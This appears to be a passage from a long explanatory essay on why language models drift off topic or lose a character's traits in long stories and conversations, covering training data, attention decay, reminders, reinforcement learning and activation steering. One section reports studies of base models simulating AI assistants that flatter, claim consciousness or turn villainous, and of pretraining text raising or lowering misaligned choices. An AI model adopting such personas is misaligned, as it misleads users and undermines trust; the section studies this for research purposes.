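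The model also picked up characters from the corpus. Writers on ChooseYourStory, the site whose stories Walton had collected, noticed that some of their characters' names appeared suspiciously often in the game. According to TV Tropes, a website about storytelling conventions, players joked about characters such as Kyros and Count Grey, who kept turning up in unrelated adventures. Neither source counts the appearances, but the small size of the corpus makes them plausible. A story of 50,000 words takes up about 300 kilobytes, which is 1% of a 30-megabyte corpus but less than a thousandth of 1% of GPT-2's original training text. If Count Grey walked into Professor Hale's study, the cause would be the same stories that were meant to keep the model writing fiction.

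Players found the second version much more coherent than the first, but Walton had also made the model 13 times larger, so it is unclear how much the corpus helped. The model still repeated itself after fine-tuning, and Walton told Harris that this took a good deal of work to control, especially at low temperatures. *Here Be Dragons* reports that Walton penalised words the model had already used.

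### Stories a three-year-old could follow

Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, took the opposite approach and trained small models only on simple stories. They suspected that small models write badly partly because their training text covers too much. A model trained on Wikipedia, for example, has to learn English and a great many facts at the same time.

The training stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both instruction-tuned. When Eldan and Li asked for short stories that a small child would understand, the models kept writing much the same story, even at a high temperature. So they listed about 1,500 basic words and required each story to include a random verb, noun and adjective from the list. With 500 words of each type, this would allow 125 million combinations. Some requests also specified a feature such as dialogue or a bad ending. Given the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient"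 and asked for a bad ending, GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl called Lily whose roof falls in on the decorations in her room.

The models trained on these stories were all base models. Most had between 1 million and 35 million parameters, and the largest had about 80 million. To grade them, Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings, many of which stopped mid-sentence, and had each model complete every opening ten times at temperature 1. GPT-4 then scored the completions out of ten, as if a student had written them, for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening, the last of which is the most relevant to drift.

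In the table, width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, and layers are the successive stages of processing.

| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, width 64, 8 layers | 6.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| TinyStories, width 256, 8 layers | 7.7 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| TinyStories, width 768, 1 layer | 7.4 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| TinyStories, width 768, 8 layers | 8.6 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
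| GPT-2 small, 125 million parameters | 5.4 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-2 large, 774 million parameters | 6.4 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.9 |

The TinyStories models with a width of 256, which have fewer than 10 million parameters, kept to the story's opening much better than a GPT-2 with 774 million, even though Eldan and Li cut off GPT-2's completions where they began to loop. Depth mattered more for consistency than for grammar. At a width of 768, going from one layer to eight raised the consistency score by 2.1 points and the grammar score by 1.3.

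One of the paper's examples illustrates the marks. In the opening, a dog knocks down the snowman that Sara and Ben have built. The largest GPT-2 continued with Sara's hand on a little red button, a snowman covered in real hair, and Ben saving the world. A TinyStories model with about 2.5 million parameters had the children shout at the dog, feel sorry for it and consider making it a snowman. This continuation stayed on topic but was repetitive, with the dog wagging its tail and licking the children's faces three times in one paragraph.

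The smallest models did lose track of the story. In another opening, a girl called Lucy climbs a ladder against a wall, the ladder falls, leaving her stuck at the top, and a park ranger shouts up to her. A model with 1 million parameters had Lucy answer that she was going to help, and then the two of them went to the park. GPT-4 gave this continuation 2 out of 10 for consistency. A model with 8.3 million parameters kept the ladder in the story, but had the ranger help Lucy reach the top, where she already was.

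The comparison favours the TinyStories models in some ways. The openings were children's stories, the only kind of text these models were trained on, while GPT-2 was trained on many kinds of web page and had to infer the genre from a few sentences. GPT-4 also graded the completions, and the TinyStories models were trained to imitate text written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The stories were short and the context was only 512 tokens, so the results show that the models could finish a story of a few paragraphs without losing the subject. They don't show whether the models could do the same for a chapter.

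Still, the gap in consistency is large, and narrow training text explains it well. A TinyStories model can't turn a story about soup into a restaurant review because its training text contains no restaurant reviews.

### SimpleStories and the price of narrow text

A model trained on TinyStories can't write about Inspector Marsh either, because its vocabulary comes from a small child's world. It is poorly suited to describing a dimmer switch or a murder inquiry, and it can't imitate a terse narrator of the 1930s. TinyStories was also narrow in ways that Eldan and Li had not intended. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues found in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) that 59% of its stories contained the words "once upon a time", and nearly 17% contained "a little girl named".

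The models learned these habits, much as AI Dungeon 2 learned its recurring characters. Finke and colleagues trained a single-layer model on TinyStories and measured how strongly each token led to each other token. Of about 10 million such links, the strongest was from the start of a text to "once".

Their replacement, SimpleStories, has about 2 million stories each in English and Japanese, all written by the instruction-tuned GPT-4o-mini. Each request set a theme, a topic, a style and a narrative feature, for example a story about betrayal, set in a haunted place, in a noir style, with an unreliable narrator. A third of the requests also described an author, such as a pedant or a hopeless romantic. Each request also specified a part of speech and an initial letter for the first word, to keep the stories from all beginning alike. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears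 in 7.5% of the stories.

GPT-4o-mini did not always follow the specification closely. When Finke and colleagues showed the same model finished stories and asked it to pick the original labels from the full list, it got the topic right 49% of the time but the style only 14.5%, compared with about 4% for random guessing among the 23 styles. The model may have misjudged some stories, and some styles overlap, such as "whimsical" and "playful". A writer who plans to train a model on labelled stories should still check that the stories match their style labels.

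Finke and colleagues' SimpleStories models had between 1.25 million and 35 million parameters. In their tests, a GPT-based judge gave these models higher marks than a TinyStories model with 68 million parameters, including for coherence. Much of the gain came from a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which used about 4,000 tokens in place of GPT-2's 50,000. With the same network design and stories, the new tokenizer alone raised coherence by 27 points out of 100. Finke and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build a matching tokenizer for TinyStories, so the effect of SimpleStories' more varied stories is uncertain.

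For someone who wants to write fiction with a base model, these datasets are mainly useful for showing that even a tiny network can stay on a subject if its training text contains few others. Walton's game shows that training a broad model further on stories does not have the same effect. A model trained from the start on a large amount of fiction for adults and little else would fall between the two. It would probably know fewer facts and not write lamp reviews, but it could still drift between hundreds of genres.

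### Unrelated documents in one training window

Developers also decide the order of the training text. The model processes this text in windows of a fixed length, for instance 2,048 tokens. Most documents are shorter than that, so developers usually join several end to end, with a marker between them, until they fill the window. The documents are normally in random order, so one window might contain the last pages of a detective story, then a lamp review, then a recipe for soup.

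Suppose four 512-token documents fill the window. An average token has about 1,024 tokens before it, but only about 256 of those come from its own document. The other three quarters don't help predict it. If the model can read across the markers, as it can in the simplest set-up, it has to learn to ignore most of its context.

This might encourage abrupt changes of topic in two ways. First, the model learns to predict unrelated text after an end-of-document marker, so a story that reaches the marker may turn into a review. Software can prevent that by stopping at the marker, and AI Dungeon 2 removed such markers from the model's output. Second, and harder to fix, a model trained on text where distant passages were often irrelevant may give too little weight to distant text, such as the opening of a long story, even without a marker. The Marsh story became a lamp review without a marker, so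 only the second effect could have contributed to that change.

In *In-Context Pretraining*, Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) used software to reorder the training documents so that those on similar subjects were next to each other. They treated the collection as a map on which similar documents are close together, and looked for a path that visits every document once. This avoided the repetition that would have come from grouping each document with its closest matches. They trained base models of 0.3 billion to 7 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of web text, and compared them with models trained on the same documents in random order.

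The models trained on related documents did 8% better on average at learning from examples in the prompt, 15% better at reading comprehension and 5% better at reasoning over long contexts. They were also 16% better at staying faithful to the context. One test of faithfulness is to give a model a passage in which the true answer to a question has been replaced with a false one. A faithful model answers from the passage rather than from what it learned in training.

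Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested more arrangements in *Analysing the Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, using base models of 1.3 billion parameters. Some windows mixed documents from every source, some drew on a single source such as Wikipedia, and some combined similar documents found by a search program. In another arrangement, documents shared a window but the model could not read across the boundaries between them. Blocking the earlier documents improved both prediction and performance on other tasks, which suggests that unrelated text had been a distraction. Grouping similar documents also helped, with reported gains of 11.6% in learning from examples, 9.8% in recalling facts and 7.2% in using the context.

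The two studies agree that unrelated neighbouring documents do some harm, although the harm may be small in larger models. Meta's developers prevented Llama 3 from reading across documents during training. They reported in their 2024 paper that this restriction made little difference in ordinary training but mattered when they continued training on very long sequences.

None of these researchers measured whether a story stays on topic. The closest thing they measured was faithfulness to the context. A story's facts often differ from the real world's, so a model that relies on its context should be more likely to keep Marsh in 1931. But it would also keep the Marsh story's mistakes, such as placing Edinburgh on the south coast of England. The tests also used human-written text and asked for short answers, so they reveal little about how a model continues its own story for pages. To see whether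 packing causes drift, researchers could train two models that differ only in packing, have both continue the same openings, and count the changes of subject that follow a marker separately from those that do not.

### Labels for source and genre

Another option is to keep all the varied text but tell the model where each piece came from. The best-known early example is *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), a language model of 1.63 billion parameters. In training, every passage began with a control code, a label for its source or type, such as Wikipedia, horror or reviews. The model learned to predict each token from the label and the earlier tokens together:

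$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1}, c)$$

Here $c$ is the label and $x_1 \ldots x_n$ are the tokens of the passage. This is the same product as for any base model, except that every factor also depends on the label.

To generate text with CTRL, the user puts a label before the prompt. When the prompt was "A knife", the horror label produced a frightening scene, and the reviews label produced a statement that the knife did its job well. Hua and Raley found a copy of CTRL alongside GPT-2 in AI Dungeon's code, and Walton took the idea of penalising repeated words from CTRL.

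Like a title page in a prompt, a label is evidence about the document, but it is stronger evidence because it was correct throughout training. Suppose that after a page of the Marsh story, a model gives odds of 99 to 1 that it is continuing a novel rather than a review. If the next paragraph is about a dimmer and is 20 times more likely in a review, the odds fall to about 5 to 1, which leaves a 17% chance of a review. If a reliable label had first raised the odds to 9,999 to 1, the same paragraph would leave a chance of about 0.2%. Software can also keep the label at the front of the context when the oldest pages no longer fit.

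A label constrains only the features it describes. "Detective novel" makes a review unlikely, but Marsh could still become talkative, since many detective novels have talkative characters. Eldan and Li tried more specific labels in TinyStories-Instruct, a variant of their dataset. Each story follows a header with one or more randomly chosen items from a list of four, which are a one- or two-line summary, a list of features, some words to include and a sentence that must appear. To get a new story, a user writes such a header and lets the model continue. Despite the dataset's name, the model learned only to predict documents that begin this way.

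GPT-4 graded these stories on how well they matched their headers. The model with a width of 768 and eight layers scored 8.4, compared with 9.3 for GPT-4's own stories. With a single layer, the score was 5.8, probably because a model that shallow has trouble connecting the story to a header far above it. A similar header for Marsh could state her traits as well as the plot, but someone would first have to produce many detective stories with accurate headers.

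A model trained with labels may do worse without them. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, each document came with the web address of its source, such as en.wikipedia.org. For the last 10%, the model trained on the documents alone so that it would work without the label. A base model of 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched an ordinary one on a range of standard tasks while using a third less text.

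Replacing the addresses with meaningless codes worked about as well, which suggests that the benefit comes mainly from marking which documents belong together. But readable addresses are more useful in prompts, because users can choose or even invent them. Putting wikipedia.org before a prompt made harmful text less likely, and an invented address, factquizmaster.com, improved answers to general-knowledge questions. A novelist could similarly try an invented address for a detective fiction magazine. Gao and colleagues did not test whether an address's influence lasts through a long story.

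### What a base model expects an AI assistant to be

Training text also determines how a model writes familiar types of character, such as the AI assistant. By 2025 the web contained a vast amount of writing about chatbots and many transcripts of conversations with them. A forum post, *What is the Base Model Simulation of Human AI-Assistant Conversation?*, describes how DeepSeek V3.1's base model, trained on such material, simulates these conversations. Each prompt was a single sentence introducing a conversation between a human and Claude-5, GPT-5 or Grok-5, none of which existed when the model's training data ended. The post draws on 50 continuations for each name, sampled at temperature 1 and up to 2,000 tokens long.

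Many of the outputs were incoherent, and a few turned into stories about AI or extracts from research papers. In most of the coherent ones, the model first extended the opening sentence with a version number and a description of the assistant, sometimes in the style of a press release, and then wrote a conversation that matched the description. One introduction described Claude-5 as trained to behave like a delusional conspiracy theorist who believes he is human, and in the conversation Claude claimed that the Nazis had won the First World War. Another set the scene in Boston in 2017, and its GPT-5 gave curt answers and said it was conscious.

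The conversations also shared themes. Assistants praised vague or pseudo-scientific ideas. Sometimes the supposed human was plainly another chatbot, and the two exchanged increasingly lavish compliments. Some assistants became villains found only in novels. In one continuation, the human typed "Shut up!" at Grok, which replied with an ellipsis and a stage direction describing its dejection.

The post gives no counts for these themes, and its author chose the most striking examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an instruction-tuned model, had rated each assistant as aligned or misaligned (roughly, well or badly behaved), but the author ignored the ratings after finding that some were far off. The author calls the experiment nowhere near sufficient. It does show that a single sentence leaves the character of an "AI assistant" largely undefined, and that a few words of description, even the model's own,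 can define it. Because DeepSeek's model was already trained, the experiment can't show which training documents were responsible.

Developers care about this because they build their assistants from base models. *The persona selection model*, from 2026, argues that an AI assistant is a character the model simulates, and that the character's traits largely determine how the assistant behaves. If so, web text about AI could influence assistants as well as the stories that models write.

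Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models on text that differed in its coverage of AI. They trained one model on ordinary text, which includes a good deal of discussion of dangerous AI, and another on text with documents about AI filtered out. For two more, they added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly or about systems that behave well. They then presented each model with situations in which an AI has to choose what to do.

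The model trained on ordinary text gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate to 9%, and filtering also lowered it, while adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it. The model trained on the bad examples is an important control. It was also trained on extra synthetic text about AI, but its rate rose, so the content of the documents must have mattered and not just their number. After all the models received the same kind of further training as assistants, the differences between them were smaller but did not disappear.

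This is much stronger evidence that training text shapes a simulated character than the DeepSeek experiment was. In fiction, if most detectives in the training text are talkative, a prompt that calls Marsh terse has to overcome that pattern, and adding stories about quiet detectives might help. But Tice and colleagues measured how a character responds when asked a question. A character could start with the right traits and still lose them after forty pages of the model's own writing.

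## Characters that fade over a long conversation

Most measurements of how characters fade come from instruction-tuned chatbots. A developer usually defines a chatbot's character or task in the system prompt, a few lines at the start of the context. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how long chatbots keep to it by having two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other.

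### Two chatbots and a probe question

Each copy gets its own system prompt. One might be "Always reply in French" and the other "You are very happy! Always respond with lots of joy." One copy begins with a randomly chosen question, for example about celebrity culture, and the two copies talk for eight rounds, each sending one message per round.

To test the French speaker, the researchers return to each round, replace the partner's message with a probe question such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and have the chatbot answer again. A short program scores the answer from 0 to 1, in this case by estimating the probability that it is in French. The probe never enters the main conversation, so it cannot remind the chatbot of its instruction. Some probes are deliberately difficult, such as one that asks the joyful chatbot to describe its most disappointing experience.

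Li and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts and ran 200 conversations between random pairs of them. Llama 2 70B-Chat followed its own prompt less and less over the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 did better, but its adherence still fell by about 10%. Llama also began to follow its partner's instruction, although it had seen only the partner's messages. In fiction, Marsh might similarly become chatty after a long scene with a chatty salesman.

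Only one of the five prompt categories described a character. The others covered languages, answer formats, multiple-choice replies and facts to remember, which a program can score more easily than traits such as terseness or a dislike of gadgets. The results therefore show that chatbots follow their opening instructions less closely as a conversation goes on, but are less direct evidence about personality.

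### How attention works

Li and colleagues suspected that attention caused the fading. Attention is the mechanism that lets the network use information from earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. It operates in many parallel units called heads. Each head gives every token in the context a weight and combines information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. The weights add up to 1, so more weight for one token means less for the others.

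Let $\alpha_{t,i}$ be the weight a head gives to token $i$ when the context contains $t$ tokens. If the opening description takes up the first $s$ tokens, its share of the head's attention is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{s} \alpha_{t,i}$$

Attention decay is a fall in the share of attention that a character's description receives as the conversation grows. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 50-token description of Marsh would receive 10% of it in a 500-token context and 1% in a 5,000-token context. The hypothesis is that the character fades because the description has less influence on each new token.

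Li and colleagues tracked one attention head of Llama 2 7B over 12 conversations. The share of its attention that went to the prompt stayed almost level while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one turn and the next. If attention spread evenly over a growing text, the share would fall in a smooth curve. They proposed a geometric explanation. A network represents each token as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the tokens of a short prompt tend to point in similar directions. They proved that in a simplified network, text the model writes by itself stays close to this narrow range, while text from another speaker can widen it. The proof omits parts of a real network and assumes that the remaining parts never push a token out of the range, so it shows how the pattern could arise but not that real models work this way.

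Attention decay is different from running out of context. In these experiments, the system prompt was part of the input at every step, but the model gave it less attention. When a story outgrows the context window and the software drops the opening, the opening's share of attention becomes zero. No change to the weights can recover it, so someone has to put the description back. If Marsh has changed, the writer should first check whether the opening is still in the context.

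### Split-softmax and its cost

If too little attention causes the drift, increasing it should help. Softmax is the function that turns a head's scores into weights. Li and colleagues' remedy, split-softmax, adjusts the weights afterwards:

$$\alpha'_{t,i} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi(t)^k}{\pi(t)}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{if } i \le s \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi(t)^k}{1-\pi(t)}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{if } i > s \end{cases}$$

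The setting $k$ lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values have a stronger effect. Suppose the description receives 10% of a head's attention and $k$ is 0.5. Its new share is the square root of 0.1, or about 32%. Each token of the description gets about 3.2 times its earlier weight, and every other token gets about three quarters. The method needs no retraining, but the user must be able to change the model's internal calculations.

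Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two other methods on Llama 2 70B-Chat. One repeats the system prompt before some or all of the partner's messages, and the other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. To test whether the methods harmed the chatbot's performance, they asked it questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, in the middle of a conversation. All three methods lowered the exam scores, and stronger settings lowered them more. For the same drop in score, split-softmax kept the chatbot to its instructions at least as well as the other methods. It worked best early in the conversation, while repetition worked better later but used up much of the context. Classifier-free guidance did very well in the first round and then weakened. The comparison used only five system prompts.

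This success is weak support for the hypothesis, because extra attention would probably strengthen an instruction even if something other than lost attention had weakened it. The exam scores also wouldn't measure a drawback that matters in fiction, which is that the rest of the story gets less attention. In the example, its share falls from 90% to 68%, and the rest of the story includes the clue Marsh found a page ago.

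### Reminders for a simulated student

Reminders are easier to use because they require no access to the model's internals. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested several reminders in 1,200 conversations. One model played a student with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms telling a friend about the school day, and another model played the friend. Each sent 14 messages per conversation. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.6 35B played the student, and none of these was a base model.

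After every four messages, all four models rated those messages on 18 ADHD symptoms without seeing the student's description, for a total score between 0 and 54. Without reminders, the score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the student showed few signs of ADHD.

Leins and colleagues tried three kinds of reminder:

- the student's full description, repeated word for word
- two fixed sentences asking the model to remember its persona and reflect it naturally
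- a new instruction of two to four sentences, written by a monitoring model that compared the latest ratings with the first ones

On the fixed schedule, the software sent reminders after messages 8, 16 and 24. On the adaptive schedule, it checked the score after every fourth message from the 8th to the 24th and sent a reminder if the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. The friend never saw the reminders, and the software removed each one after the student's next reply.

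| Reminder | Schedule | First score | Last score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Two fixed sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full description | Adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Two fixed sentences | Adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| New instruction | Adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

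The last column covers only the second rating onwards, because no reminder could affect the steep early fall. Over the whole conversation, the new instructions reduced the drop from 19.9 points to 7.7, or by about 61%. This is less than the 87% in the last column, but still much better than the other reminders.

Repeating the description only when drift appeared had no overall advantage over repeating it on a fixed schedule. The score crossed the threshold so often that conversations on the adaptive schedule typically received four full descriptions or five short reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule. The full description worked somewhat better than the two-sentence reminder, which had no statistically clear effect for students with moderate symptoms.

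The effects also wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the score barely changed from one rating to the next if a reminder came between them, and fell by about five points if none did, although that figure includes the early fall. The student's improved replies stayed in the context after the reminder was gone, but they were not enough to maintain the character. Two more reminders per conversation raised the last score by only 0.3 points with the full description and 1.3 points with the short reminder.

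The new instructions probably did best because they identified the specific fault. In the Marsh story, the equivalent would be a note that she has made three jokes in a row and should cut the salesman off, instead of another copy of her description. But the monitoring model used the same 18 symptoms as the judges, so some of the improvement may come from targeting what the judges measured. It also used the student's behaviour in the first four messages as its target, even if the model had played the character badly there. No people checked the ratings. Some of the decline may not be loss of character, since a student who has already talked about forgotten homework may have moved on to something else.

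### Training a model to stay in character

Another approach is to train the model on long conversations, as Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. Their models played a stranger making conversation, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient in therapy. Simulated patients often recovered from depression within a few turns.

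The researchers used an instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.1 70B, as a judge. Their main measure, prompt-to-line consistency, is the share of a character's lines that fit the description:

$$C = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

Here $P$ is the description, $r_t$ is the $t$-th of the character's $T$ lines, and $J$ is 1 if the judge finds that the line fits the description and 0 if not. Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines that contradict none of the character's earlier lines. For the last measure, the character answers multiple-choice questions about its description during the conversation.

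One character, Ethan, grew up in Wisconsin and works for a brewery, according to his description. But in his first line, he claimed to come from the Pacific Northwest and work in search and rescue. Asked about a memorable rescue, he described climbing down a cliff to reach a hiker with a broken leg. This story contradicts his description but fits his previous line. In longer conversations, Llama and Mistral characters generally matched their descriptions less and their own earlier lines more. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the inconsistent lines agree with one another, which looks like self-conditioning.

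To correct this, they first fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, already instruction-tuned, to predict the next line in about 39,000 lines of simulated dialogue. They then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote new conversations, the judge scored each line, and an algorithm called PPO made high-scoring lines more likely. These are the prompt-to-line scores:

| Role | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
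|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 |

Fine-tuning achieved almost all of the gain for the stranger, but reinforcement learning mattered for the student and the patient. The high scores held up in conversations of up to 60 lines. The share of inconsistent lines fell by about 95% for the stranger, 97% for the student and 72% for the patient. Abdulhai and colleagues claim to have reduced inconsistency by over 55%, but that figure seems to come from the 58.5% rise in the stranger's consistency score.

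Those figures depend on the judge, which supplied both the rewards and the final scores. Its judgments matched human ratings in 75% to 90% of cases, depending on the role. In one published example, a student who likes to connect different subjects links Homer to Greek tragedy and philosophy. The judge wrote that the student's lines matched the description but marked three of the five as contradictions, which seems to be why the student scored only 0.4. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise a character for changing with good reason. A model trained this way to play Marsh might never contradict her description, even after a case that ought to change her.

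### Other explanations for the drift

A rival explanation to attention decay is that a tuned model slides back into its default manner as an assistant. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that training on human ratings tends to make models cheerful, which suits a friendly stranger better than a depressed patient. In their tests, two larger tuned models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, scored 0.97 and 0.99 for prompt-to-line consistency as the stranger, but only 0.64 and 0.46 as the patient. Leins and colleagues left out students with mild or no symptoms because earlier work had found hardly any drift in them, which also fits this explanation. But the evidence is ambiguous, because a symptom score that starts near zero has little room to fall, and a patient may reasonably cheer up after talking to a therapist.

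*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses a broader version of this idea, in which a model talking without a human partner settles into the manner that its training reinforced most. But a default manner does not explain why Ethan moved to the Pacific Northwest, or why Llama picked up its partner's instruction. Copying from the context explains Llama's behavior better. In another of Abdulhai and colleagues' conversations, Deborah, a community liaison from West Virginia, talks to Emilia, who loves the parks of Duluth. Within a few turns, both are repeating the same sentence about a community liaison who finds solace in Duluth's parks, which combines Deborah's job with Emilia's love of the parks.

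Length alone does not explain the drift either. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that one tuned model kept to its assistant character in conversations about coding or writing but drifted away from it in conversations about therapy and philosophy. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 23 tuned models in long coding sessions and found that compaction, which replaces older parts of a session with a summary, did not reliably undo the drift. If the amount of text were weakening the system prompt's effect, shortening the text should have helped. A single reminder restored most of the intended manner. However, the models were reading transcripts from other systems, so the experiment does not show how far each would drift on its own text.

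Several causes most likely act together. If the description had less influence, the model would be more prone both to copying and to falling back on its default manner. A reminder would counter all of these causes, so reminders are useful in practice but are poor evidence about which cause matters most.

### What might apply to base models

Copying and self-conditioning should also occur in base models, since GPT-2's repetition loops involved both, but the pull towards the assistant character should not, at least in a detective story. A base model may have a weaker pull towards whatever is common in its training text, which would gradually turn an unusual detective into an ordinary one.

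Attention decay is harder to predict in base models. Li and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B before and after its training on human feedback, and the tuned version gave the system prompt a larger share of its attention. So the base version's attention to the prompt also decays in dialogue, and it starts lower. But they regard a model continuing its own text as equivalent to a chatbot writing one long reply, and the prompt's share hardly changes within a reply. If they are right, attention decay would be a bigger problem in a game like AI Dungeon 2, where the player keeps adding text, than in a story the model writes alone. Base models also drift when they write without interruption, as in the Llama 2 biographies, so attention decay cannot be the only cause.

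Tuned models learn to treat system prompts as instructions, and *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studies what happens when a persona loses that privileged position but remains in the conversation. A base model gives no part of its prompt that status, so a sentence telling it to remember its persona would just be a strange line in a novel. A writer could instead put the reminder in the narration ("Marsh had not spoken since breakfast and saw no reason to start") and delete it after the next paragraph if it becomes repetitive. Even a character with a well-kept backstory might need such reminders after several chapters.

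Split-softmax could run on any base model whose internals are accessible. Reinforcement learning could also start from a base model, but the trained model would no longer be a base model, and rewarding consistency might reduce the variety of voices that made the original attractive.

To find out which causes apply, researchers could have a base model and its tuned version each write the same long scene twice, once with a curt Marsh and once with a warm, helpful one. They could then use Li and colleagues' probe questions to measure how quickly each character fades. If the assistant's manner is the main cause, the tuned model should lose the curt Marsh much sooner than the warm one, and the difference should be smaller in the base model.

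Testing attention decay requires keeping the length constant. Between Marsh's description and the probe, researchers could insert equally long passages in which she stays in character, becomes chatty or does not appear. If length matters most, she should fade about equally in all three, but if copying matters more, she should fade most after the chatty passage. Each passage should have a model-written and a human-written version, because Li and colleagues' theory implies that the human text would draw more attention away from the description.

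## Steering the topic of GPT-2-XL through its activations

Split-softmax increases a model's attention to text already in its context. Activation steering directly changes the network's internal values, called activations, so it can push a story towards a topic that isn't in the context. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple form of it on GPT-2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter base model that Nick Walton fine-tuned for AI Dungeon 2.

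### Layers and the residual stream

GPT-2-XL represents each token in its context as a list of 1,600 numbers. The list passes through 48 layers in turn. Each layer uses the list and what attention brings in from earlier tokens to compute 1,600 new numbers, then adds each one to the matching number in the list. After the last layer, the network converts the most recent token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

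The residual stream is the running total that passes from layer to layer. Because every layer works by adding to it, a program can also add its own numbers between two layers, and the later layers will process them with the rest.

This can change the topic predictably only if the model stores topics in a fairly simple form. Turner and colleagues, like many researchers, assume that a network represents a feature such as "this is about weddings" as a direction in activation space, and that this direction stays about the same across texts. Moving the activations along it should then make text about weddings more likely, whatever the prompt is.

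### Activation addition

Turner and colleagues call their method activation addition. It has four steps:

1. Choose two short prompts that differ in the feature you want, such as "Love" and "Hate", or "weddings" and a blank space.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream just before a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second record from the first. The difference is the steering vector.
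4. Run the model on the real prompt, add a multiple of the vector before the same layer, and let the model continue.

If $h^l$ is the residual stream of the real prompt just before layer $l$, and $h_+^l$ and $h_-^l$ are those of the two contrasting prompts, the steered value is

$$h^l_{\text{steered}} = h^l + c\,(h_+^l - h_-^l)$$

The coefficient $c$ sets the strength, and a negative value steers away from the feature. The method involves no training and does not change the model's weights.

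In a toy example, a model's residual stream has only two numbers. The prompt "weddings" gives (3, 6) and the blank gives (1, 5), so the steering vector is (2, 1). The Inspector Marsh opening gives (1, 3). The rest of the network uses the first number as its score for the token "dress" and the second as its score for "lamp", and these are the only two tokens.

| Coefficient | Steered residual stream | Probability of "dress" | Probability of "lamp" |
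|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 2) | 5% | 95% |
| 0 | (1, 3) | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | (3, 4) | 27% | 73% |
| 2 | (5, 5) | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | (9, 7) | 88% | 12% |

The vector raises both scores, but it raises the score for "dress" twice as fast. In GPT-2-XL, dozens of layers come between the addition and the output, so users have to find a good layer and coefficient by trial and error.

The second prompt cancels much of what the two prompts have in common. In one of Turner and colleagues' failed examples, they paired "Love" with a blank second prompt, and GPT-2-XL still completed "I hate you because" with insults. When the second prompt was "Hate", the model turned the sentence into a declaration of love.

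"Weddings" is a single token, so the wedding vector changes the residual stream of just one token, at the start of the real prompt. It affects later text only through attention, so its influence might fade as a story grows, as the system prompt's did in Li and colleagues' chatbots. It would disappear once the software dropped the opening from the context. Turner and colleagues generated 40 tokens at a time in their wedding test, too few to show either effect.

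### Weddings and unrelated text

Turner and colleagues first measured how the wedding vector changed GPT-2-XL's predictions of existing text. They took 300,000 web documents, half of which contained at least one of nine words such as "bride" or "honeymoon", and split them into sentences. They added the vector before layer 16 with a coefficient of 1. For comparison, they put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence without changing the activations. The table gives the perplexity as a fraction of the unmodified model's, so a figure below 1 means better prediction.

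| Method | Wedding-related sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| The word "weddings" in the prompt | 0.890 | 1.132 |

The steering vector and the added word "weddings" were about equally helpful for predicting wedding sentences, but only the word made other sentences harder to predict. Steering is therefore not equivalent to inserting a word. However, "weddings" is out of place before an unrelated sentence, and a more natural prompt might have done less harm.

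The vector also barely affected GPT-2-XL's general knowledge. On nearly 30,000 fill-in-the-blank questions, such as what a salad spinner removes, the right answer was among the model's top guesses about as often with the vector as without it.

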